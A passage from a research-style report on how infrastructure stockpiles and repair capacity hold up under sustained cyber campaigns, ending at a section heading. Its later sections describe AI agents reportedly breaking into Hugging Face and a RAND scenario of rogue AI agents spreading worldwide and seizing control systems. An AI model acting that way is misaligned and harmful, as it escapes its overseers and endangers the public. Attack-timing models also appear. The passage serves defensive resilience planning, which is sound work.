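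Repeated outages can also reduce how much a store can hold. Vodafone told RBC-Ukraine that its batteries had lost part of their capacity from constant undercharging, so masts sometimes shut down much sooner than they should have. The model doesn't include this loss because S is fixed. Food stocks don't shrink in this way, but generators wear out and repair crews become exhausted.

By early 2026, the limit may have been battery capacity. UNN's *Blackouts, frost, and shelling* reports that lifecell had equipped 94 per cent of its network to run for up to ten hours, and that modern lithium batteries need three or four hours of continuous power to recharge. Lifecell's sites were without power for more than 16 hours a day on average. Eight continuous hours of electricity would be more than enough to recharge such a battery, but it would run out during the 16-hour outage that followed. UNN also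 blames the cold and extra traffic from people whose home internet had failed.

Even so, lifecell said that over 90 per cent of its network was working nationwide, and Vodafone's availability in Kyiv never fell below 78 per cent. Generators and emergency crews kept many masts going after their batteries would have run out. Russian missiles and drones caused most of the damage behind these outages, so the case supports the arithmetic of how repeated attacks drain a stock, but it offers little evidence on whether hackers could produce the same pattern.

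### When attacks outpace repairs

The same reasoning applies to repairs. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the velocity of attack (how fast an attacker causes damage) with the velocity of recovery. Each cyber attack may be reversible, but a backlog builds up if attackers cause new damage faster than engineers can repair the old. Bahrami and colleagues call the result "permanent degradation".

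If an attacker disables 12 sites a week and crews restore 10, the backlog grows by two a week and reaches 52 after 26 weeks. This happens even though the crews restore 260 sites in that time and no single repair takes unusually long.

The ratio of the two velocities, sites disabled to sites restored, is 1.2, but the size of the backlog also depends on the number of sites involved. With 120 sites disabled and 100 restored each week, the ratio is the same but the backlog reaches 520. Some sites will be out of action even when the ratio is below one. If the attacker disables ten sites a week and each takes a week to restore, about ten are out of action at any time, however many spare crews are available.

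Most of this damage is also too short-lived to call "permanent". If the attacks stop after 26 weeks, crews restoring ten sites a week clear the backlog in just over five weeks. By the paper's own figures, a grid whose largest transformers had been destroyed could wait between 18 months and three years for replacements. Buffers therefore have to last only until the attacks end and the crews have caught up. Bahrami and colleagues point out that recovery could be much slower if an attacker had corrupted the backup copies, because engineers would then be restoring damaged systems.

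The paper doesn't measure the velocity of attack or of recovery. It suggests using AI benchmarks for the first and data on infrastructure resilience for the second, but a benchmark counts the test tasks a model completes, and nobody knows how to convert that count into power stations disabled per week. The paper acknowledges that the ratio of the two velocities needs calibrating for each sector and that nobody has tested recovery from continuous attacks across a regional grid.

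The rates are also unlikely to stay constant for 26 weeks. An attacker can disable only working sites, and fewer of these remain as the backlog grows. Suppose the region has 200 sites and the attacker disables 6 per cent of the working ones each week, which is 12 at first. If crews still restore ten a week, the backlog is about 27 after 26 weeks, roughly half the earlier figure, and eventually levels off at 33.

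*Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience* (Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove, 2023) models this levelling-off in a military supply vehicle under attack by malware, with automatic defences and sturdy parts working to restore it. In each unit of time, the malware removes a fraction M of the vehicle's remaining performance, and the defences restore a fraction B of what it has lost. Performance then settles at B/(M + B) of normal. If M is 0.1 and B is 0.3, it settles at 75 per cent, and swapping the two values lowers that to 25 per cent.

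In this model, performance never falls to zero as long as there is some repair, even when attacks are three times as strong as the repair, but it never returns fully to normal while the attacks continue. Whether 25 per cent is a disaster depends on the minimum service required. Kott and colleagues assume that repair speeds up as damage grows, which is plausible for software but less so for a utility with a fixed number of engineers. They also let the rates change over time and show how to estimate them from experiments on a test vehicle. Nobody has done the equivalent for a water company under continuous attack.

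Learning can change the rates in either direction. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that attackers can rebuild a lost cyber capability much faster than a navy can rebuild a submarine, and that AI may speed this up. But some steps, such as creating convincing online accounts and identities, may remain slow. Defenders who repel an attack may also improve their security permanently. If better security lowered the attack rate from 12 sites a week to eight after the first two months, the crews would have no backlog left two months later.

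Repairs don't always last. *Compound Environmental Operating Stress and Cyber-Induced Pump Disruption in Water Distribution Networks* (2026) simulated 192 cases of disrupted pumps in two model water networks. Pressure recovered at least once in 129 cases but reached a lasting recovery in only 103, and it relapsed at least once in 65. Counting a network as repaired when pressure first returned would overstate lasting recoveries by a quarter. If only eight of the ten weekly repairs in the earlier example lasted, the backlog after 26 weeks would double to 104.

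Pressure returned at least once in 94 of 96 cases in one of the two networks, but in only 35 of 96 in the other. A single recovery rate for a whole country's water supply would hide differences like these.

### Waiting for the right moment

An attacker who can strike only once or twice with a given tool has to decide when to use it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) built a mathematical model of that decision in *Timing of cyber conflict*. The attacker may lose a way into a target's systems by using it, but may also lose it by waiting.

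The model has three main ingredients.

- Stealth is the chance that the way in still works in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence is the chance that it still works if the attacker doesn't use it, so it is a kind of shelf life.
- The stakes are how much the attacker would gain from using it today. The attacker knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones.

The best policy is to set a threshold and strike whenever the stakes reach it. If the threshold is too low, the attacker wastes the tool on a minor occasion, and if it is too high, the tool may expire unused. Let p be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, and g the average gain when they do. With w as the value today of a gain one period later, the value V of holding the tool is

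V = p(g + w × stealth × V) + (1 − p)(w × persistence × V).

The first part covers the periods when the attacker strikes, collects the gain and perhaps keeps the tool, and the second covers the periods when the attacker waits.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. Each year the stakes are a number from one to six, all equally likely. A gain next year is worth 90 per cent of the same gain today, and using the tool halves its chance of surviving the year. If an unused tool has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving the year, the attacker should use it on any roll. If that chance is 80 per cent, the attacker should wait for a three or higher, and if it is 100 per cent, for a four or higher. Stealthier tools should be used sooner. When an unused tool has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, the attacker should wait for a three or higher if using it would almost certainly mean losing it,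 but should use it on any roll if doing so adds no risk of loss.

An attacker also has more reason to wait when very high stakes are possible but rare. If the stakes double with each face of the die, from one to 32, the same formula raises the threshold from the third face to the fourth at a shelf life of 80 per cent. When the stakes never change, as for a thief selling stolen card numbers, the attacker gains nothing by waiting and should use the tool as soon as possible and for as long as possible.

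For an attacker who wants to cause a shortage, the stakes are highest when stocks are low. An outage is hard to hide, so the attack has low stealth. Old control equipment may go years without an update, so an unused exploit has a long shelf life. These conditions favour waiting until stocks are low. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low. Even if a water company sees no attacks for a year, an intruder may already be in its network, waiting for a drought.

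Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four cases, including Stuxnet and Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which hit 30,000 workstations and was cleaned up within four days. Three cases fit the model. In the fourth, they conclude that China acted too early when it cut off rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. Importers responded by developing other sources, which made the same threat less effective in the future. But Axelrod and Iliev estimated the stakes and shelf lives after the events, without knowing the attackers' reasoning. They had so much freedom in choosing these estimates that it would be hard for any case to count against the model.

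Better defences can shorten the time an attacker's way into a system keeps working. Axelrod and Iliev expected a growing trade in undisclosed software flaws to shorten it too, because more people would find each flaw, and AI tools that search for flaws should have a similar effect. If a way in has an 80 per cent chance of still working after each month, an attacker who waits six months for winter has about a one-in-four chance of being able to use it. Frequent updates therefore make attacks harder to time, although they may also push the attacker to strike sooner.

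The model suits the start of a campaign better than the later attacks, because it treats the stakes as outside the attacker's control. In the household example, the first outage lowers the stock from seven days to four, which raises the stakes for the second. Axelrod and Iliev leave out this kind of dependence, though they say including it would be appropriate over very short intervals. An attacker with many ways in can use the first attack to lower stocks instead of waiting for them to fall.

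### A game of hidden takeovers

In a longer contest, the attacker and the defender may each regain control many times. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which two players compete for one resource, such as a computer or a password. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, but neither can see who is in control until they move. Each player's score is the share of time they hold the resource, minus a penalty for their moves.

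Suppose a defender reinstalls a computer's software every week. An attacker also breaks in once a week and controls the computer until the next reinstallation.

| Defender reinstalls | Attacker knows when the last reinstallation was | Attacker's average share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Every Monday | No | 50% |
| Every Monday | Yes | Nearly 100% |
| At random, once a week on average | No | 63% |
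| At random, once a week on average | Yes | 63% |

The percentages follow from the rules of the game. An attacker who learns that the defender reinstalls the computer every Monday can break in each Monday evening and keep control until the following week. Random timing prevents this if a reinstallation is just as likely tomorrow whether the last one was yesterday or a month ago, because knowing every past date then doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. However, the defender does somewhat worse with random timing than with fixed dates against an attacker who wasn't watching.

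van Dijk and colleagues found that the defender can do better by always waiting a short fixed time before the random wait begins, which avoids wasting moves in quick succession. They also found that a defender who moves fast enough can make the attacker give up, because each break-in costs more than the few moments of control are worth. This works only if the defender's moves are much cheaper than the attacker's. Reinstalling a virtual computer from a clean copy is cheap, while testing and restarting a pumping station is not. Some of the AI test attacks on AISI's hardest range cost only a few hundred dollars each, so attackers may not be easy to price out.

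Fixed schedules sometimes make sense. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) studies a game in which both sides have limited resources and the attacker can see everything the defender does. In that game, defending at regular intervals and attacking at random, without reacting to events, are best responses to each other. Secrecy within the organisation also matters. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the game, and an insider who leaked a list of randomly chosen dates would make them as predictable as a fixed schedule.

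*QFlip* (2019), which trains a program to play the original game, reports that the game left many questions open about players who adapt as they learn. An AI attacker would presumably adapt this way. Memoryless timing should still give it no advance warning, because there is no pattern to learn.

The game's score treats all lost time alike, but how far a stock falls depends on how the lost time adds up and whether there is time to refill. Combining the game with the depletion model gives a rough test. Suppose a defender cleans a fuel depot's computers every week and an attacker breaks in every four weeks, on days unrelated to the cleaning. The attacker then holds the depot for an average of three and a half days out of 28, or an eighth of the time. If nothing leaves the depot during that time, customers must add at least one seventh of a day's supply to their tanks each normal day, beyond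 what they use, to keep the tanks from running down. An attacker who learned the cleaning schedule could hold the depot for almost seven days in 28, and customers would then need to add about one third of a day's supply each normal day.

### What published figures and delivery dates reveal

An attacker can use published durations, such as the EU's 72 hours for households, to estimate how long an outage has to last to cause hardship. But these durations are only targets, and they don't cover restocking, which the attacker would need to know about to decide when to attack again. Keeping the targets secret would do more harm than good, because people need to see the advice to follow it.

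Delivery dates and tank levels at a particular site are more useful to an attacker, and the public has much less need to know them. Suppose a water works can store 30 days' worth of treatment chemicals and gets 20 days' worth every 20 days. Its stock falls from 30 days' worth to 10 between deliveries. If an attacker stops deliveries on a random day, the stock lasts 20 days on average, but it lasts only 10 days if the attacker acts just before a delivery.

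Randomising the deliveries, as a defender might do with software reinstallations, would be risky. A late reinstallation leaves a computer exposed for longer, but a late lorry can leave the works without chemicals even when nobody has attacked it. Ordering smaller loads more often would be safer. If ten days' worth arrived every ten days, the stock would never fall below 20 days, and knowing the delivery date would help an attacker much less. The works could keep the same tank but would need twice as many deliveries.

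Repairs can also give the attacker information. *Cyber Recovery from Dynamic Load Altering Attacks* (2023), which models recovery in a power grid, treats this as a basic difference from recovery after a natural disaster, because an attacker who notices the repairs may change the attack. The paper therefore chooses the order of repairs on the assumption that the attacker will make the worst available move at each step. This caution could delay repairs if the attacker has already gone. Restocking has the same problem, since lorries queuing at a depot show that stocks are low and that the depot matters.

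### Staggered deliveries and scattered stores

Four water works, each with a 30-day tank, could stagger their deliveries so that one of them receives chemicals every five days. Their stocks would then never all be at their lowest at the same time. The table's figures are for an attacker who picks the worst possible day to stop all deliveries.

| Arrangement | Average stock on that day | First works runs out after | Last works runs out after |
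|---|---|---|---|
| All four receive 20 days' worth together | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Deliveries five days apart, no sharing | 17.5 days | 10 days | 25 days |
| Deliveries five days apart, with sharing | 17.5 days | 17.5 days | 17.5 days |
| All four receive 10 days' worth every 10 days | 20 days | 20 days | 20 days |

Without sharing, the works whose delivery was due that day still runs out after ten days, even if deliveries are staggered. Staggering helps because it leaves neighbouring works with stock they can share, but sharing requires lorries, compatible chemicals and an agreement made beforehand. Neighbours expecting a second attack may be reluctant to honour that agreement.

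Staggering also matters when supplies are too short to refill everyone between attacks. Suppose four towns have empty stores, and before the next three-day outage a wholesaler can distribute only enough food to last one town four days. If it divides the food equally, each town gets one day's worth and all four run out. If it first gives one town three days' worth, that town gets through the outage, another gets one day's worth and two get nothing. Equal shares are fairer to the towns, but they would be a poor way to divide fuel among four sites if one were the region's main hospital.

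Spreading stores over several sites makes them harder to disable together, if people can use any one of them. *FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extended the takeover game to several resources and distinguished attackers who need to control all of them from attackers who need only one. If a city has five interchangeable fuel depots, an attacker must disable all five to cut off its fuel. If it gets its fuel from one site, its chlorine from another and its spare parts from a third, and can't do without any of them, the attacker needs to disable only one site.

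If an attacker keeps each of five depots out of action for a quarter of the time, and the outages are independent, all five are down together only 0.1 per cent of the time, but at least one is down 76 per cent of the time. The depots therefore protect a city very well if they all hold the same thing, but very little if each holds something different that the city needs every day.

It is optimistic to assume that the depots fail independently. An attacker who disabled all five at the same times would leave none working for 25 per cent of the time. A shared ordering system would make this easier, and AI agents might make it easier even without one. Scattered stores, like a hospital's fallbacks, help most when they depend on different suppliers and software.

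Hackers cannot empty household cupboards, the most widely scattered store, but they might reach the ordering systems of the few supermarket chains where most families restock. If an attacker limited deliveries between outages to what people normally eat, the shelves would look ordinary and nobody would report an outage. But the household with seven days of food would be unable to rebuild its stock, and would run out on day 27 instead of day 40.

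## How long the response takes

Four large organisations that suffered serious cyber attacks between 2017 and 2025 took from five days to more than five weeks to restore their main services. The rest of the recovery took between one month and more than four. None of them faced an attacker who kept coming back during the repairs, so a persistent campaign would probably take longer to overcome.

### What has to happen before the buffer runs out

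The time a buffer provides is decisive only if responders restore minimum service and bring the attack rate below the repair rate before the buffer runs out. Even after repairs outpace attacks, some homes in a region may still lack water because crews need time to clear the backlog.

Suppose an attacker disables three water works a day and crews restore two. At the end of day five, staff isolate the remaining works, after which the attacker can disable only one a day. The backlog peaks at five and then shrinks by one a day, reaching zero at the end of day ten. If every town has seven days of stored water, whether any town runs out depends on the order of repairs. If crews repair the works in the order they failed, none is out of action for more than about three days. If they leave the hardest job until last, a works that failed on day one may stay shut until day ten, leaving its town without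 water for three days.

The two conditions also affect each other. Repair crews need food, working phones and fuel for their vans. If minimum service fails, they work more slowly and have more trouble getting ahead of the attacker.

### An idea from nuclear war planning

Economists studied the supply side of this problem during the Cold War. Sidney Winter's *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (1963), written for the American research organisation RAND, examined how the survivors of a nuclear war could use what was left to support the population, maintain their equipment and meet other urgent needs. Winter calculated how much the surviving resources and technology could produce in a range of situations, but made no predictions. He counted a solution as satisfactory only if it was permanent. By that standard, a factory that feeds a city for a month by wearing out machines it can't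 replace is not a satisfactory solution, and neither is a water works that restarts on day six and fails again on day eight.

The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later described the same problem as a race, in a chapter of Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*. The economy would be viable if production rose enough to replace what people consumed and what wore out before stocks ran out. Otherwise, consumption would have to fall to the level of production, which would probably reduce production further. The office thought this decline would stop at some point, perhaps with an economy like that of the Middle Ages.

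Jack Hirshleifer, another RAND economist, was more hopeful. In *Economic Recovery* (1965), he expected a period of privation after a nuclear war but found nothing in the historical record to justify pessimism about eventual recovery. This is compatible with losing the race at first, since a country can let many people starve in the first winter and still be prosperous again after 15 years.

A cyber attack would leave nearly all the factories and skilled workers intact, so production could restart far sooner than after a nuclear war. But these economists mainly asked what people could do after the attack was over.

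### Time to survive and time to recover

Companies compare similar quantities when they plan for trouble with suppliers. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) uses time to recover and time to survive. Time to recover is how long a factory or supplier takes to return to full working order. Time to survive is the longest the whole system can run without losing performance while that factory or supplier is out of action. *Supply Chain Resilience Core Capacities Part 2*, in Supply Chain Management Review, calls a supply chain resilient if its time to recover is shorter than its time to survive.

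Simchi-Levi and colleagues built their model with Ford, which had about 1,400 direct suppliers at 4,400 sites. The model simulates closing one site at a time, finds the best way to share out stock, switch suppliers and idle plants, and calculates Ford's remaining losses. In results based on disguised company data, 2,773 of 4,534 sites could each have closed without reducing Ford's production, while closing any one of 408 others would have caused large losses. Some of the most damaging closures were at suppliers of cheap parts that Ford had not regarded as strategic. Ford had many suppliers that it could do without for less than a week.

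Suppliers may be too optimistic about how quickly they would recover, so Ford first worked out its own time to survive, which is how long it could manage without a part. If that was ten weeks, it hardly mattered whether the supplier needed two weeks or four, but if it was only three days, Ford had to question the supplier closely. A government could do the same with its water works, checking first those with the smallest stocks of chemicals and fuel.

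Recovery can also take much longer than the stoppage that made it necessary. Working with the car-parts maker Denso, David Simchi-Levi found that a ten-day interruption at a semiconductor wafer plant could mean six to twelve months of recovery, according to Purdue University's *Predicting the path to supply chain recovery*.

For a cyber campaign, the comparison is too strict because it uses the time needed to restore full working order, while people can get by on minimum service, which should return sooner. It is also too lenient because it treats a recovered site as safe. Simchi-Levi and colleagues argue that the damage from a disruption often depends on how long it lasts, whatever caused it, so a company can put off asking about causes. This works well for fires and floods, but in a cyber campaign, engineers who don't know the cause may restart a plant that the attacker can shut down again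 the next day.

### From the first alarm to the last repaired computer

Staff responding to a cyber attack have to notice it, identify the cause and decide what to do. They then isolate vital systems, evict the attacker, restore minimum service and rebuild everything else. These stages overlap, and staff often have to isolate systems long before they understand what has happened.

An outage is easy to notice when the attacker wants money. Colonial Pipeline carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that an employee found a ransom note shortly before 5:00 a.m. on 7 May 2021, and that the company had stopped the whole pipeline by 6:10 a.m. The intruders had been much harder to notice, and had been in the company's network since at least 29 April.

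Ireland's public health service, the HSE, missed several warnings. The accountancy firm PwC reviewed the attack for the HSE and found that the attackers got into a staff computer on 18 March 2021, eight weeks before they locked the service's systems on 14 May. Antivirus software detected hacking tools on that computer on 31 March, but it was set to record them without blocking them.

Victims outside the organisation may hear even later. In the 2026 case of a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, months passed between the access and the notification. Such a gap measures how long other people went without a warning they might have acted on, but it is a poor measure of how long the organisation took to notice, because organisations usually investigate before they notify anyone.

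An attack by AI agents might come with no ransom note or claim of responsibility. OpenAI took nine days to find that its own agents were probably behind the break-in at Hugging Face, even though the agents were running on computers OpenAI controlled.

Colonial and the HSE decided to cut connections, and did so, much faster. Colonial needed little more than an hour, and the HSE took its national network offline on the morning of the attack. But stopping the threat this way also stopped all or much of their service. Keeping a service running with its connections cut is much harder, and needs preparation that neither organisation had made.

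### Four recoveries

The timelines below start on the day each organisation discovered the attack. They come from Colonial's announcements and Blount's testimony; Maersk chairman Jim Hagemann Snabe's account at Davos in January 2018 and later press reports; PwC's review of the HSE; and statements by the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR).

| Organisation | First service restored | Main service | Full or nearly full recovery |
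|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Some short branch lines after 2 days | Main lines restarted after 5 days, normal deliveries after 8 | Some finance systems still returning after a month |
| Maersk, 2017 | Some new bookings after about 2 days | Servers and office computers reinstalled in 10 days | About 2 months |
| Ireland's HSE, 2021 | Hospitals worked on paper from the first day | About half of applications back after a month | 99% of applications after 130 days |
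| JLR, 2025 | Some invoicing and parts systems after 25 days | First production restarted after 38 days | Normal output after about 11 weeks |

Full recovery took at least twice as long as restoring the main service in every case. People needed buffers for much less time than the months a full rebuild could take, so planning from rebuild time alone would overstate how long buffers must last. The clearest example is the shipping company Maersk, where Sandworm's NotPetya malware wiped computers throughout the business. Snabe said that staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 office computers in ten days, and that the company handled about 80 per cent of its normal volume during that time by working around the missing systems.

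JLR had less to fall back on, because nobody can run a modern car plant with paper records. It could sell cars it had already built, but the stoppage spread to its suppliers. Many of them had little cash in reserve, and small parts makers were running out. The British government offered to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan, partly to protect the suppliers.

Even Colonial's five-day shutdown caused thousands of filling stations to run dry. The region still had fuel in storage, but people rushed to fill their tanks. Some stations stayed empty for days after the pipeline restarted because lorries had to deliver to each one.

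Luck and the attackers shortened some of these recoveries. The gang that attacked the HSE gave it the decryption key free after six days, and PwC thought that recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without it. Colonial paid $4.4 million for a key, but it was slow to use. Maersk lost nearly every copy of the data that controlled who could log in to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the office there offline before the malware arrived, according to Wired.

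Colonial's attackers wanted a payment, and NotPetya spread automatically, with nobody monitoring Maersk's recovery. Another attack on the rebuilt computers on day 11 could have extended Maersk's ten-day rebuild to several weeks. An AI system that nobody controls might have no use for a ransom and no reason to provide a decryption key. AI could shorten some repairs, for example by checking thousands of computers for traces of the attacker, but these four cases are too old or too poorly documented to show by how much.

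### Six days of work and a seven-day buffer

Suppose a town has seven days of stored water when an attack stops its waterworks. Staff need two days to recognise the attack, one day to decide what to do, two to isolate the pump controls and one to restart the pumps by hand. Water flows again at the end of day six, with a day's supply left. If isolation takes four days instead, the stored water runs out at the end of day seven and the town has none until the pumps restart a day later.

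| Stage | Isolation takes 2 days | Isolation takes 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Days 1 and 2 | Days 1 and 2 |
| Decision | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Isolation | Days 4 and 5 | Days 4 to 7 |
| Manual restart | Day 6 | Day 8 |
| Result | 1 day of water left | 1 day without water |

The successful plan has very little slack, and none if the stages together take 17 per cent longer than expected. Of the four organisations, only Colonial restored its main service within seven days.

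Two fairly easy changes would make the slower response work. One is to start isolating the pumps as soon as staff detect the attack, instead of waiting a day for a decision. The pumps then restart at the end of day seven, just in time. For this to work, a manager must have advance permission to cut the connections, and some isolations will turn out to be unnecessary.

The other is to ration water. If people start on day three, they have five days' worth left to last six days and need to cut their use by about 17 per cent. If the town waits until day six, when the pumps should have been running, it has two days' worth to last three days and has to cut use by a third. If it waits until day seven, it has to cut use by half.

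These times cover only the return of water, not the time needed to refill the reserve. With quick isolation, the town has one day of water left when the pumps restart. If it can add a quarter of a day's supply each normal day, it needs 20 normal days before it can survive another six-day outage. An attacker who returns before then could leave the town dry, even if the response goes as well as it did the first time.

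But the town may do better the second time. If the pump controls are still isolated and staff recognise the attack at once, they may need only one day for the manual restart, and the remaining water will last that long. Cutting the response by five days is worth as much here as adding five days of storage, and may well cost less. But response time is harder to verify in advance than storage, because an inspector can't easily measure how fast a crew will recognise an attack it has never seen.

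### Restarting the grid after a cyber attack

Electricity is the hardest service to fit into such a timetable, because so many others depend on it. After a total blackout, engineers begin with the few power stations that can start without outside electricity. They send power along a chosen line to a larger station, start that one, and reconnect customers in small groups so that supply and demand stay in balance. Spain and Portugal went through this after their blackout of 28 April 2025 and, with nobody interfering, had restored nearly all supply by the next morning.

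US energy authorities expect a cyber attack to complicate this work. In 2017 the federal energy regulator FERC and NERC, the body that sets reliability rules for the North American grid, studied how utilities would restart the grid after losing the computers they use to monitor and control it remotely. The participating utilities believed they could still do it, but more slowly and with many more people. Staff would have to go to substations, read the instruments, operate switches by hand and report back by phone or radio. Utilities also need these staff for repairs, which they couldn't do at the same time.

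In its own assessment that year, the US Department of Energy judged the country well prepared for most power cuts but found gaps in its readiness for cyber attacks, including a shortage of specialists, poor information about how an attack was affecting the grid, and confusion over who was responsible for what. Utilities have lent each other line crews after storms for decades, but cyber specialists are harder to lend because each utility has its own mix of equipment and may be expecting an attack itself.

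Engineers also can't always trust their instruments after a cyber attack. Storm damage such as a fallen pylon is easy to see, but an attacker may have changed a display to show a safe voltage when the real one is unsafe. Checking every reading slows the response, but acting on a false one could damage a transformer and turn a blackout of days into one of months.

The US defence research agency DARPA aimed to make recovery possible within seven days of an attack that had overwhelmed the utilities. In November 2018 it tested its tools on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, where engineers and security specialists tried to restart a small isolated grid while another team kept attacking it. This is one of the few exercises to test restoration during a continuing attack. The substations were real, but there were only a handful of them, and the attackers were people. Seven days was DARPA's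 goal, not a measured recovery time. It is more than twice the EU's 72-hour target for households.

### Deciding without knowing who is attacking

In 2025 RAND ran an exercise to see how the US government might respond to a global cyber attack by AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the same scenario. The participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

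They first learned of a huge attack on robots, drones, driverless vehicles and the control systems of water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States, and similar attacks were reported elsewhere. Nobody knew who was responsible. The story then jumped ahead a week, by which time investigators had traced the attack to AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. Their motives were unknown.

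| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

The response participants wanted depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter further action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists had, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks and stop it from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it, so a wrong guess in the first days might rule out the right response later.

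Some measures made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. Participants would have strengthened the defences of vital infrastructure and military communications, isolated data centres that might be compromised, and prepared to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Governments could begin this work on the first day. In the seven-day example, this lets the town begin isolation before anyone has identified the attacker.

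The participants also found that they lacked many of the means to respond:

- a way to shut down selected systems without shutting down all of them, and arrangements with the companies that make and run them
- a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system, trace its origin and tell an accident from a deliberate attack
- communications they could still trust if the AI had got into the telephone and internet networks
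- backup systems for finance, food, health care and other vital services
- a way to attack the rogue AI.

They didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk or how to disconnect it safely, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. They also worried that an emergency shutdown could itself cut people off from things they needed. In two of the runs, they discussed the public's reaction but couldn't agree on whether civilians should help, for example by destroying robots that might be dangerous.

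The designers chose the week between the two parts, so it is not evidence that attribution takes a week. Two-thirds of the participants were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and nobody had to carry out a decision or see whether it worked. The exercise is better evidence of what experienced people thought they would need. Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread as far as the one in the scenario. If they were right, larger household stores would have given the government time that it had no good way to use.

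### When the AI has already spread around the world

A second RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), looked for ways to stop such a system. It considered the most extreme case, an AI that has spread or is about to spread worldwide and threatens the survival of the US government or of large numbers of people. Michael Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, looked only at measures with global reach that the United States might take quickly and alone. He found three such measures, none of them reliable.

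The most destructive response is to explode nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere, so that electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Strong pulses reach only a fairly small area, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses of unknown length between them while the atmosphere recovered. Data centres might survive because their walls weaken the pulse. The power grid could be badly damaged, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The pulses would also threaten the reserves people were living on.

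Shutting down the internet would be less violent but hard to do. The US government might be able to shut down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But most lookups would keep working for about a day, because many other computers store copies of the information. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. Stopping the main networks from passing on traffic would require control of many foreign companies. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Cutting off the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but an AI could still use the remaining connections.

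Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove it before reconnecting, without using the internet to coordinate the work. The shutdown would also disrupt payments, industrial control systems and emergency services, so it could start using up buffers in places the AI had never attacked. Vermeer doesn't estimate how long removal would take, and without an estimate nobody can say how large a buffer would have to be to cover it.

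Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible to use up the computing power it needs, while others would find and delete it. The programs sent to delete it could use whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to rely on machines it had broken into. But they might need so much independence to succeed that people could lose control of them too. Vermeer thinks this approach is more likely to work than the other two, but nobody has built such tools for this purpose and he calls them highly speculative.

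The preliminary study leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a particular data centre, although Vermeer thinks they would probably be a critical part of any response. They would cause far less damage and could be much quicker, if responders knew which data centre to cut off and had the authority to do it. He recommends that governments agree on such plans with each other and with companies before a crisis, since negotiating during one would use up part of the buffer.

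## Keeping a minimum service running without outside networks

Emergency stores run out, but a service can continue for as long as its inputs keep arriving and people can operate it. Because nobody can predict how long a campaign would last, governments have begun asking utilities to be able to run a reduced service while cut off from outside networks. In July 2026, most of the American water utilities caught in a two-day cyber attack did this by running equipment by hand. Australia's target is three months, but there is much less evidence that operators could keep going that long.

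### A tank and a hand-operated pump in Minnesota

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit the control systems of more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the pump at the treatment plant stopped. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that the town drew on a storage tank and asked residents to save water. Within a couple of hours, workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow.

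Braham's tank only had to last until someone got the pump running by hand. Otherwise, it would have had to last until someone repaired the controls, and similar repairs have taken large organisations days or weeks. A utility that can switch to manual operation can therefore manage with a much smaller store.

Nine water systems in Michigan also reported attacks, and most of the affected utilities in both states kept operating by hand, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (2026) describes how crews shut down the control computers and drove out to work the equipment themselves. But in Clayton County, near Atlanta, a pump station failed in the middle of the night, and officials briefly told people to boil their water.

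The FBI confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, told NPR that he couldn't recall operations being affected at so many targets at once. The security firm Tenable suspected a group linked to Iran, but by mid-August the US government had not named anyone. The attack is good evidence that small utilities can get through the first day of manual operation, but it provides little evidence about whether they could keep going for sixty days or cope with an attacker who damages the pumps themselves.

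### How a four-day limit can become open-ended

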